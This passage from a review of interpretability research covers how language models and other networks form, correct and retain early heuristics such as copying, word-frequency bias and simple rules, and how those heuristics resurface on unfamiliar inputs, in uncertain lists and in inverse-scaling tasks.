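Even so, it learned tasks like naming capitals at about the same point in training as the normal model. Its final accuracy averaged 19.5% over 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it did better than the normal model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. It also developed function-vector heads and still relied on them.

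These abilities therefore do not require a strong induction stage, even though heads go through one in normal training. Training may convert induction heads because they are available and already gather information from the context. Singh and colleagues' hybrid strategy likewise reused part of an in-context learning circuit but could develop without it. But Şahin and colleagues did not eliminate copying completely, so weak copying could still have helped.

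### Copying heads after the answer changes

Copying can also influence a model after a better strategy has begun to determine its answers. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts that define endings for invented words. Two endings might mean "big" and "small", and two others "one" and "many". The prompt shows three of the four combinations of size and number and asks for the fourth, so a model that copies the most similar example gets one ending wrong.

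In OLMo-2-7B, the most similar example initially influenced the answer more than the word in the question that called for a different ending. That word became the stronger influence between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model did not write the right form with any regularity until about 3.6 trillion.

At each checkpoint, the researchers silenced the five attention heads that most favoured the copied answer. Silencing them had as large an effect at 1,049 billion tokens as at 168 billion, so copying still influenced the model well after the reversal. By then these heads contributed very little directly to the final scores, which suggests that most of their influence passed through other components and would have been missed by an analysis of direct contributions alone.

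In Qwen3-8B, which almost never preferred the copied answer, silencing the equivalent heads had no more effect than silencing random ones. Copying may have less influence in models that are better at the task, although silencing five heads could be too little to reveal its influence.

Yang and colleagues also penalised ten copying heads during further training of a smaller model, to try to make it combine the endings. The penalty almost eliminated these heads' attention to the misleading example, but the model never produced the missing form. In Dahiya and Blondin's experiments with names, counteracting the copying was enough to produce much of the improvement. This is probably because their models only had to choose between two names already in the sentence, while Yang and colleagues' model had to construct an answer that was not in the prompt.

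### Neurons that adjust for word frequency

The influence of word frequency, the earliest language-modelling heuristic, can also be traced in trained models. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the last feedforward layer that move predictions towards or away from overall word frequencies. They studied these neurons mainly in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

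Suppose "the", "her" and "Vale" occur in the ratio 4:2:1. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers are 2, 1 and 0, and subtracting their average gives 1, 0 and −1. Adding these values to the three words' scores makes common words more likely and rare ones less likely. The same calculation for the whole vocabulary gives what the researchers call the token frequency direction.

To find neurons that act along this direction, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding the scores' component along the frequency direction constant. If most of the change disappeared, the neuron had affected the loss mainly through word frequency. This method alters only one neuron at a time, so it can't assemble a rule from unrelated parts of the model, as a mask can.

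When one neuron is more active, it brings the model's predictions closer to overall word frequencies, as a remnant of the unigram rule would. Surprisingly, it does this by lowering the scores of common words, which works only if the model already favours those words too much. For example, if the model gives three words, ordered from most to least common, probabilities in the ratio 16:4:1, subtracting 1, 0 and −1 from their base-2 scores changes the ratio to 4:2:1.

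This neuron therefore looks more like a correction to the unigram rule than a leftover piece of it. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that, on average, the model is biased towards predicting common words more often than their frequency justifies. Michaelov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from regressions on model outputs. Neither result shows where the bias comes from. Stolfo and colleagues also examined only finished models, so their work doesn't show when in training the neurons formed.

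### Following features through training

Researchers have recently tried to follow features from one checkpoint to the next. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a particular word ending. Analysing each checkpoint separately produces lists of features that are hard to match up, so a crosscoder learns one shared list for several checkpoints.

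*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to three checkpoints of Pythia 1B, taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. One feature, which detects the word piece "ans", as in "vans", had lost most of its influence by the last checkpoint. Of its total effect across the three checkpoints, 53% came at the first, 33% at the second and 15% at the last.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to parameters instead of activity. They study the output matrix, which they call the readout, and sort its features by whether they fade early, persist or emerge late. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganises between roughly steps 500 and 1,600, around the time the models' predictions move away from bigrams.

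A change in outputs during this period may therefore come from the readout. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia 1B at step 1,000 ranks "is" above "are", as if it were following the nearest noun or the more common verb. But when He and colleagues passed the same internal state through the final checkpoint's readout, "are" ranked higher. The internal state already contained the information needed to choose the right verb, but the readout at step 1,000 did not yet express it.

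They also trained small models that differed only in how quickly the readout learned. When the readout learned faster, the outputs caught up sooner with what the internal states contained, but the final loss changed little. So two models could appear to abandon a heuristic at different times even if their other layers developed at a similar pace.

Dates based on attention patterns avoid this problem because they don't depend on the readout. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used these patterns to date induction heads and the heads that attend to the previous token in three models, including Pythia 1B. The heads formed between 0.3% and 2.1% of the way through training.

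The timeline for bigram subnetworks depends on the readout, since the mask search uses each checkpoint's own embeddings and output matrix. Trained embeddings and output matrices alone made bigram subnetworks much easier to find in random layers, so changes in them during training could account for part of the improvement up to step 4,000. Running the search at every checkpoint with the final embeddings and output matrix would show how much of the improvement, and of the later decline, comes from the layers themselves.

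## Tests of whether a discarded rule returns on unfamiliar inputs

A network can retain the parts of an old heuristic without ever using them again. To test whether the heuristic returns, researchers give the network inputs unlike its training data and compare its answers with the old rule's.

A network can fail on unfamiliar inputs for many reasons, so errors alone do not show that an old rule has returned. Stronger evidence would meet four conditions:

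- On unfamiliar inputs, the network's answers match one specific early rule.
- Earlier checkpoints followed that rule.
- The final network does not follow it on familiar inputs.
- The same internal parts produce the rule both times.

If the network's answers on unfamiliar inputs match no rule, it may be guessing. If no earlier checkpoint followed the rule, the rule may be new. If the network still follows the rule on familiar inputs, it has not discarded it. If different parts of the network now produce the rule's answers, the network has reached the same behaviour through a different mechanism. *Position* applies similar reasoning to explanations of how a network works. A correct explanation should predict what the network does on inputs altered to preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts.

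### Counting, nesting and the first symbol

The vestigial circuit mentioned at the start comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training strings. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

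Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The unfamiliar test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so each string satisfied one rule and broke the other. A third rule accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket.

| String | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Familiar | Accept | Accept | Accept |
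| `(()(` | Familiar | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `)(` | Unfamiliar | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| `()))((` | Unfamiliar | Accept | Reject | Accept |

A network that rejects `)(` could be applying the nesting rule or just checking the first symbol. Its answer to `()))((` shows which, because only the nesting rule rejects both strings.

Checking the first symbol is a sensible early heuristic, because no properly nested string starts with a closing bracket. But on familiar strings, this rule accepts half of those that a network should reject, so its accuracy is only 75%, whereas all 270 networks reached at least 99%.

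Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 judged the unfamiliar strings by the first symbol and gave nearly identical answers to individual strings. The other 12 learned the counting rule, as did all 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay. Networks with two or three layers varied between counting and nesting, but none ended up using the first symbol.

Many of the one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase. Li and colleagues infer this mainly from accuracy, which they measure against the nesting rule. About 55% of the unfamiliar strings start with a closing bracket, so a network that judges strings by their first symbol rejects those and scores 55%.

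Answers to individual strings could be checked at only five saved checkpoints. At those checkpoints, one-layer networks with accuracy between 54% and 56% almost always based their answers on the first symbol. Deeper networks sometimes had the same accuracy without following that rule, so accuracy alone would have been a misleading sign of whether a network used it.

### How well the bracket result meets the standard

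The 18 networks clearly followed the first-symbol rule on unfamiliar strings and clearly did not rely on it alone for familiar ones. The evidence that they had used the rule earlier is weaker, because the published training histories leave out checkpoints with less than 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The histories therefore show the rule only on unfamiliar strings, after the networks had already mastered the familiar ones.

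The evidence does not include a network that judged familiar strings by the first symbol and then stopped doing so. A network using that rule would be easy to recognise, because it would get about 75% of familiar strings right and its errors would all be strings like `(()(`.

It is also unknown whether the same parts of the networks were responsible throughout. Li and colleagues hypothesize that a vestigial circuit remains because the networks learn to suppress an early mechanism on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. The apparent phases during training support this, as does the effect of weight decay, which earlier studies had suggested prunes such leftovers. But none of the ablations isolates a first-symbol circuit. They focus on attention heads that track nesting, and the one-layer networks had no such heads.

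In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, turning off weight decay barely affected the bracket network's accuracy, but its attention became less uniform and shifted towards particular positions. Counting works well with uniform attention, whereas checking the first symbol requires attention to one position. Training without weight decay might therefore let a first-symbol check develop late, as well as letting an old one survive.

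The network may be applying one rule to both familiar and unfamiliar strings, rather than suppressing an old rule. Suppose it accepts a string only if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket. This rule gets every familiar string right, because all the familiar strings with equal numbers are properly nested. The unfamiliar strings all have equal numbers, so the first symbol alone determines the network's answer. An old rule would then seem to have returned only because of the choice of test strings.

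In that case, the first-symbol check would still be contributing rather than being suppressed. Weight decay could remove it without raising the loss, since counting is enough for familiar strings. Its contribution might show up in familiar strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. If the network rejects `(()(` less confidently than `)())`, which has the same imbalance in the other direction, the first symbol may still be affecting its score. A proper test would compare many such strings that contain the same brackets in different orders.

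### Ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings

Li and colleagues also ablated the learned attention patterns by making every attention head attend equally to all the positions available to it. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

Redundant mechanisms may replace one another on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, removing a heuristic's old components might not change what the network does on familiar strings, even though those components still determine what it does on unfamiliar ones.

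Some heads in the deeper networks looked like leftovers because they interfered with the rule the network was following. These heads respond to what the researchers call violations, which are positions where the string up to that point contains more closing brackets than opening ones. In `()))((`, the violations are at positions 3, 4 and 5.

A violation-detecting head attends mainly to violations. A sign-matching head attends to them only if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attends to the remaining positions. The string `()))((` has equal numbers of each, so the sign-matching head attends to positions 1, 2 and 6 instead of the violations at positions 3, 4 and 5, which show that the string is badly nested. The same happens with every unfamiliar string.

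Networks with either type of head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. But removing the attention patterns made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less and those with sign-matching heads follow it more.

Li and colleagues think the sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to track nesting or a useful mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. They do not consider the heads vestigial, because these heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay.

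This argument, like the first-symbol hypothesis, assumes that weight decay removes vestigial circuits. That is plausible for a circuit with no remaining use, but an old head that still helps with familiar strings could survive weight decay and cause errors only on unfamiliar ones. Tracking the sign-matching heads through training would show whether they formed before or after the network began to follow the nesting rule.

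An earlier study of classifiers, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), compared neurons that respond mainly to one class at different times in training. Selectivity in the early and intermediate layers rose during the first few passes through the data and then fell. Ablating individual selective neurons did much more damage during this early period than later, so the paper describes those that remain as a vestige. This is better evidence for a leftover mechanism than the bracket networks provide, but it does not show an old rule returning on unfamiliar inputs.

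### A partial replication

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 new three-layer networks on the bracket task. As in the original experiment, most learned the counting rule and some learned the nesting rule, although the training data favoured neither.

They then changed the proportions of the training data by adding strings that both rules reject. Some were properly nested strings followed by two extra closing brackets, as in `(())))`. When trained on more of these, all 100 networks used the counting rule. Other added strings had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the closing ones outnumbered the opening ones through most of the string, as in `)))(`. Adding these raised average accuracy on unfamiliar strings from 31% to about 50%, which means that more networks used the nesting rule.

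Wang and Murfet chose the strings by their effect on λ, the measure of complexity in Carroll and colleagues' formula. Raising a rule's λ should make networks less likely to learn it. As intended, the strings that were almost properly nested raised λ for networks that used the nesting rule and hardly changed it for networks that counted. The other added strings were meant to raise λ for counting networks, but they lowered it for both kinds of network. They lowered it much more for nesting networks, so they still shifted the balance towards nesting.

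All these networks had three layers and used weight decay, but the first-symbol rule had appeared only in one-layer networks without weight decay. The replication therefore does not test the vestigial-circuit hypothesis. It shows that small changes in the training data can alter how networks treat unfamiliar strings, even when both rules give the same answer for every training example.

A similar experiment could test the first-symbol rule by training one-layer networks without weight decay on more strings that start with an opening bracket but have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rule gives the wrong answer on these strings. If fewer networks then used the first symbol on unfamiliar strings, that would suggest the rule's survival depends on how often it fails in training. The experiment would not show whether the circuit was a remnant of the discarded rule or part of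 a combined rule.

### Linear and hierarchical rules in question formation

Researchers have studied a similar change of rule in small language models that turn statements into questions. In the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the linear rule moves the first auxiliary, or helping verb, to the front, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

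The training questions are formed from statements like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", where the first auxiliary is also the main one. Moving the first auxiliary and moving the main auxiliary therefore produce the same question in every training example, so only unfamiliar sentences can distinguish the two rules.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that models can adopt the hierarchical rule long after mastering familiar sentences. Earlier studies had stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off, and reported less than 20% accuracy on unfamiliar ones. With longer training, average accuracy on unfamiliar sentences across random seeds reached 80%. Models of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often.

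*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) shows the early linear stage most clearly. After the training loss had levelled off, every model trained on the original data reached 0% accuracy on unfamiliar sentences. Random guessing would give about 25%, so a score of zero means the models were consistently following the linear rule. Some later moved towards the hierarchical rule.

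Many of these models moved back and forth between low and high accuracy instead of improving steadily. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by averaging the absolute change in accuracy on unfamiliar sentences from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where |T| is the number of checkpoints. If accuracy alternates between 20% and 80%, the average change is 60 percentage points. Throughout these swings, accuracy on familiar sentences stayed stable.

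A fall in accuracy on unfamiliar sentences could mean that the linear rule had returned. But the parameters changed between checkpoints, so training may have rebuilt the rule, as with the memorised answers that reappeared in some grokking experiments. Researchers also can't tell from familiar sentences whether a model had ever discarded the linear rule, because both rules give the same answers there. But in the bracket experiment, the first-symbol rule fails on many familiar strings, so a model with high accuracy can't be using only that rule.

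### How the training data affects which rule wins

The training data for question formation also includes statements that the model only has to copy. Some are centre-embedded, meaning that a clause interrupts the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". To predict "does", the model has to connect it with "unicorn" across the intervening clause. In right-branching statements, extra clauses come at the end, so words that depend on each other tend to be close together.

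Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 random seeds on different versions of this data. None of the models learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded statements to copy. When all the copied statements had centre embedding, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Replacing 1% of those statements with right-branching ones made hierarchical generalisation noticeably less common.

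Mixed data made more of the training runs unstable. With every mixture, the runs that stabilized ended with either 0% or 100% accuracy on unfamiliar sentences, so each stable model used a single rule for all of them. Intermediate scores came from models that were still changing.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five different structures, the models learned to apply the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had copied. On very different sentences, they answered at random, with about 25% accuracy, rather than returning to the linear rule, which would have given 0%. With 5 to 20 structures, training was often unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

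### Looking for both rules inside the same model

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) searched models trained on this task for sets of attention heads that follow each rule on their own. The search only decides which of the model's 48 heads to keep. To find the hierarchical rule, it keeps heads that give the right answers to 100 of the unfamiliar sentences. To find the linear rule, it keeps heads that do well on the training data but badly on those 100 sentences.

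At step 15,000, the full model answered 30% of unfamiliar sentences correctly. One set of its heads, the hierarchical set, scored 100% on them. Another, the linear set, scored 0% but still got all the familiar sentences right. The search first found the linear set at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical set at about step 9,000. It could find both for most of the remaining training, even as the full model moved towards the hierarchical rule.

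This is better evidence of coexistence than the bracket experiment, although a search can create the behaviour it finds, as the bigram searches in random layers did. To check for this, Ahuja and colleagues ran their search on random networks and found neither rule. They also trained models on data that included 10,000 examples consistent only with the hierarchical rule. In these models they found no set of heads that follows the linear rule, even after trying 128 combinations of settings, so a trained model does not automatically contain one.

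The results don't show that the same heads implement the linear rule throughout training, because each search can find a different set. One could test this by removing every head from the final model except those found at step 6,000. If the remaining heads still followed the linear rule, that would be much stronger evidence that the early mechanism had survived.

Some models may also lack a separate set of heads for each rule. When Ahuja and colleagues trained models with only one head per layer, they generally found neither rule. These models still answered about 70% of unfamiliar sentences correctly on average, more than models with four heads per layer. Either the two rules shared heads, or the models were doing something that neither rule describes.

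Attention patterns are also an unreliable guide to which parts of a model are responsible for its behavior. Li and colleagues examined 79 question-formation models and found that 59 had an early head that attended to the main auxiliary. These models were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule, but ablating the heads changed average accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point.

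### Old features that remain without taking over

A network can also keep a heuristic's components without going back to the heuristic. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on inputs whose values were each +1 or −1. The correct label was a function of some of these values, called the core feature. A simpler function of other values, called the spurious feature, usually matched the label but did not determine it.

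In one experiment, the spurious feature was the product of 4 values and the core feature was the product of 10. The two agreed in 90% of training examples, so following the spurious feature would have given 90% accuracy. The network eventually learned the core feature too, but mostly with different neurons. Almost all the neurons that had specialised in the spurious feature continued to respond to it.

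Qiu and colleagues tested what information remained by retraining only the network's last layer on data in which the two features agreed no more often than chance. After the network had learned the core feature, this layer could still learn to predict the spurious one from the existing neurons. The layer's original connections to those neurons also remained fairly stable, especially when the two features had agreed very often in training.

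Networks trained on data where the core and spurious features agreed in 99% of examples could still follow the core feature on inputs where the two agreed only half the time. The neurons for the spurious feature and many of their connections remained, but the core feature determined the answers. Retraining the last layer to predict the correct label on balanced data made it rely less on these neurons, which improved accuracy in networks that had not fully learned to ignore the spurious feature.

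## What language models fall back on when uncertain

Language models often have to continue a text when they lack the knowledge to do it well. Many of their errors then follow a pattern. They repeat themselves, give a common answer or complete a well-known phrase. This can look like a return to an earlier, simpler strategy, but there are three possible explanations:

- The model stored an early heuristic, stopped using it, and uses it again when its later strategies fail.
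- The model has little information about the case in hand, so it relies on base rates, meaning how often each answer is right in general.
- The model never abandoned the heuristic, which shows when nothing outweighs it.

Only the first would meet the previous section's standard for a returned heuristic. The second requires no particular training history, since an ordinary n-gram predictor can fall back from bigrams to unigrams without ever having gone through a unigram stage. When the n-gram predictors of Michaelov and colleagues fall back on a shorter run of words, they multiply its estimate by 0.4. For "met Vale" in the invented 100-word corpus, they would multiply the frequency of "Vale", which they set to at least 1 in 100, by 0.4 to get 0.004.

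### Asking for more answers than exist

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) made models uncertain by asking for more facts than the models could correctly supply. One prompt starts a numbered list of the "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The main test has 95 such questions, none with more than 15 right answers. The researchers also asked for manga by an invented artist and for biographies of obscure people.

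The researchers counted the first appearance of a wrong answer as a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement. They counted any later appearance of an answer as a repetition. They also looked for degenerate text, which rephrases earlier statements or follows a repetitive pattern, such as a list of web addresses that differ by one letter.

Larger Pythia models gave more right answers than smaller ones, but they also hallucinated more and repeated themselves less. This was still true when the prompt did not ask for 25 answers. As model size increased, the average number of repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. For invented subjects, where every answer is wrong, the share of hallucinations rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

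Longer training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself, while later checkpoints produced more correct answers and more hallucinations. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, generally caused a similar shift, except in the largest Llama 3 model, which more often stopped early or changed the subject.

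Most of the tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced repetition but led to more hallucinations and fewer right answers. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models also hallucinated more when prompted to list only facts they were sure of.

Within a single output, models tended to move through the fallbacks in the opposite direction, giving right answers first, then hallucinations, then repetitions. Ivgi and colleagues found that this order was very unlikely to be random (p < 10⁻⁸ for every combination of model and dataset). Part of the order is unavoidable, because a model can't repeat an answer before giving it, and once it has listed all five Olympic colours, any new colour is wrong. The move from hallucination to repetition is more informative, because a model could start repeating itself as soon as it runs out of right answers.

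Degenerate text is harder to place in this order, because the comparisons between models counted only hallucinations and repetitions. The main evidence comes from the biographies. In Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens, distinct tokens typically make up 70% to 80% of the total. In the weaker models' biographies, this share fell below 50% after about 150 tokens. The fall was gradual, which suggests that degenerate text lies on a continuum that ends in exact repetition.

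### Does the order of fallbacks match the order of learning?

The fallbacks appear in a consistent order during training, which differs from the order of the early n-gram stages. A model that returned to the first n-gram stage would write almost nothing but "the", commas and full stops, as Chang and colleagues' models did at the start of training.

To repeat a whole answer, a model must copy from the current text. According to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, copying heads had already started to form by the first checkpoints that Ivgi and colleagues describe, which had been trained on at least 2 billion tokens. Ivgi and colleagues' results are therefore of little use for learning what happens to the n-gram heuristics that came before copying.

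A simpler explanation for the order is that each fallback requires more knowledge than the last. A model can repeat "blue" just by copying, but it must have learned what manga titles look like to invent one. Larger models and longer training would then produce the same order even if no fallback were left over from an earlier stage.

A model can also get stuck in a loop late in an output without a stored heuristic returning. If a text has already repeated a line five times, the line will probably come again, so copying it is a reasonable prediction. Greedy decoding then makes the loop hard to leave. Induction heads also remain active in many trained models, so copying may have influenced the output before the loop began. Measuring how much these heads contribute to each answer in the list would show whether their influence predates the loop.

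### Predictions that approach a constant

In other networks, mostly image classifiers, the fallback is much simpler. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a single fixed prediction. It was usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction for a network that has to ignore its input:

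f* = argmin (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the right answer for training example i, L is the loss, and the minimum is over all constant predictions f. With cross-entropy loss, the solution is the frequency of each class. If a training set contains 60% cats, 30% dogs and 10% birds, the best constant prediction is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its average loss is 1.30 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for giving each class a probability of one third.

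The experiments covered eight datasets, with test inputs such as blurred faces, sketches of objects and product reviews from unfamiliar customers. To measure how unfamiliar the inputs were, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell them from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant.

Kang and colleagues trace this to how each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. The weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and training inputs tend to lie along them. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so their signal weakens from layer to layer, while the biases stay the same.

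In the animal example, suppose that the biases alone would give cats, dogs and birds probabilities in the ratio 6:3:1, and that a clear photograph of a bird adds 4 to the bird's score. (Adding 4 to a score multiplies its share by e⁴, or about 55.)

| Signal from the photograph | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (adds 4) | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| Half (adds 2) | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |

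When researchers calculated what trained networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, the result was close to the best constant output. They also proved, for a simplified type of deep network, that the output can become very small if the signal falls outside a narrow range of directions. The proof doesn't guarantee that the remaining bias matches the class frequencies, which depends on whether the training examples nearest the decision boundary have the same mix of classes as the full set.

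The constant depends on what the network is trained to predict. In one experiment, networks predicted the reward for each possible action, which was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5, so the best constant favours abstaining. The networks did abstain more often as the images became noisier.

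Some unfamiliar inputs had the opposite effect. Handwritten digits altered to mislead the classifier produced stronger signals than normal digits and moved its predictions away from the constant. Networks trained to estimate age from photographs approached the constant when faces were blurred, but predicted higher ages when the images contained speckled noise, perhaps because the noise looked like wrinkles. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore still activate learned features strongly.

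### The constant and the unigram stage

For a model that predicts the next token, the best constant prediction is the unigram distribution, which gives each token its overall frequency in the training data. Language models approach this distribution early in training, and the theory of Kang and colleagues would predict the same output for very unfamiliar text. However, they did not test next-token prediction, and the two behaviors could have different causes.

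Their mechanism fits the third explanation best, since the biases contribute to every prediction and familiar inputs merely outweigh them, so nothing has to be switched off and on again. The mechanism also gives sensible base rates when the input is uninformative. The experiments don't show whether the biases date from early training or have changed continually since then.

The regressions on model outputs and the token-frequency neurons described in earlier sections suggest that language models also retain information about word frequency. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) argues that they encode a unigram prior, and links it to a direction in the internal state from which the model computes its output scores. This is more consistent with models still using the frequency heuristic than with their retaining it unused.

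Yet the uncertain models in the list experiments invented titles instead of writing strings of common words. A request for manga by an unknown artist gives no clue to the right title, but it makes clear that a title should come next. A hallucinated title can therefore be a kind of base-rate prediction of what usually follows a request of that form.

### Familiar phrases that override instructions

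Base rates are a weaker excuse when the prompt makes the right answer clear. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a contest for tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Three of the 11 winning tasks set familiar text against an instruction:

| Task | Instruction | Right answer | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
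| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains the misspelling "prios" | prios | priors |
| Redefine | Treat π as 462 and give its first digit | 4 | 3 |

People agreed with the right answers in every example checked. On Memo Trap, most model families got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions strengthened the trend on Resisting Correction in two families.

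The larger models' errors in Resisting Correction seem to come from using something more advanced, rather than from returning to an early heuristic. The smaller models usually repeated the misspelling correctly, which takes little more than copying. Preferring "fonder" requires matching a whole proverb, which a model probably learns to do long after it learns word frequencies and word pairs.

Almost every text that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" continues with "fonder", so that would be the right prediction without the instruction. But people have no trouble following the instruction. The best explanation for the models' failure is that they still use memorised phrases in ordinary prediction and give the instruction too little weight.

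This imbalance can change with model size and prompting. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the 11 tasks improved again in sufficiently large models. With a single worked example in the prompt, performance on every task either recovered in this way or stayed flat as models grew. The example doesn't change a model's parameters, so some of the failures must have come from how the models used the prompt.

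### Common answers to uncommon problems

Frequency can also influence answers to problems where it is irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It got 51% right when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing lists of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

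GPT-4's errors could be very fluent. When the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded by shifting each letter 12 places, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common in internet text.

Base rates may explain part of this. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, describe a model's preference between two answers as

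log odds = prior log odds + evidence from the prompt.

Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours a rare word over a common one by 4 to 1, but the common word occurs 20 times as often. The combined odds then favour the common word by 5 to 1. Choosing it would be sensible for an unreliable decoder of ordinary messages, but McCoy and colleagues deliberately included improbable ones. If a model decoded every letter reliably, word frequency should no longer matter.

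To measure the prior alone, Cheng and colleagues gave three small language models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. No shift was more likely than another, but each model consistently preferred some shifts. One favoured a shift of three, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses it. If so, this preference could hardly have formed during the unigram stage, since it depends on knowledge of ciphers. The researchers stress that their prior summarises a model's behaviour and need not exist as a separate object inside the model.

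Training models to reason step by step reduced the effect of frequency but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% and 100%), but used far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter version. The researchers suggest that probability could affect both how the model writes each line of reasoning and how it chooses between different lines.

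More recent models make similar errors by reusing entire solutions where they don't apply. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) changed 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with different answers, and found that models sometimes gave the original puzzle's stock solution. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models answered 84.9% of genuine riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of questions worded like riddles but with literal answers. More reasoning does not always help, since *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

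These studies show that models use familiar material even when the prompt rules it out. None of them followed the models through training, so they can't show that giving the familiar answer was once the models' usual strategy.

### Behaviour hidden by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence that a behaviour can disappear and return, but the behaviour is usually something the finished model could do until training on different data interfered, rather than an early heuristic. In 2023, Kotha and colleagues studied capabilities that language models had apparently lost in fine-tuning. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), a different prompt could restore these capabilities, so they were still present.

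*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) used retraining to test whether a model still had knowledge it appeared to have forgotten. The model's accuracy on one task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on another. The researchers then retrained it on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered, and since the retraining data did not include the facts being tested, the model must have kept knowledge of them.

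Palit and colleagues worked out how such knowledge can become hidden. They trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with each group's answers drawn from a different half of the possible answers. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed. It partly returned as the model learned the new facts, even though group A never reappeared in the training data, and then slowly declined.

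The collapse came mainly from a change in scores that A's facts shared. Suppose the right answer, "Boston", scores 5 and "Lyon", from B's half, scores 2. If training adds 4 to every answer in B's half, "Lyon" wins 6 to 5, even though the score for "Boston" hasn't changed. When the researchers subtracted the average change in scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

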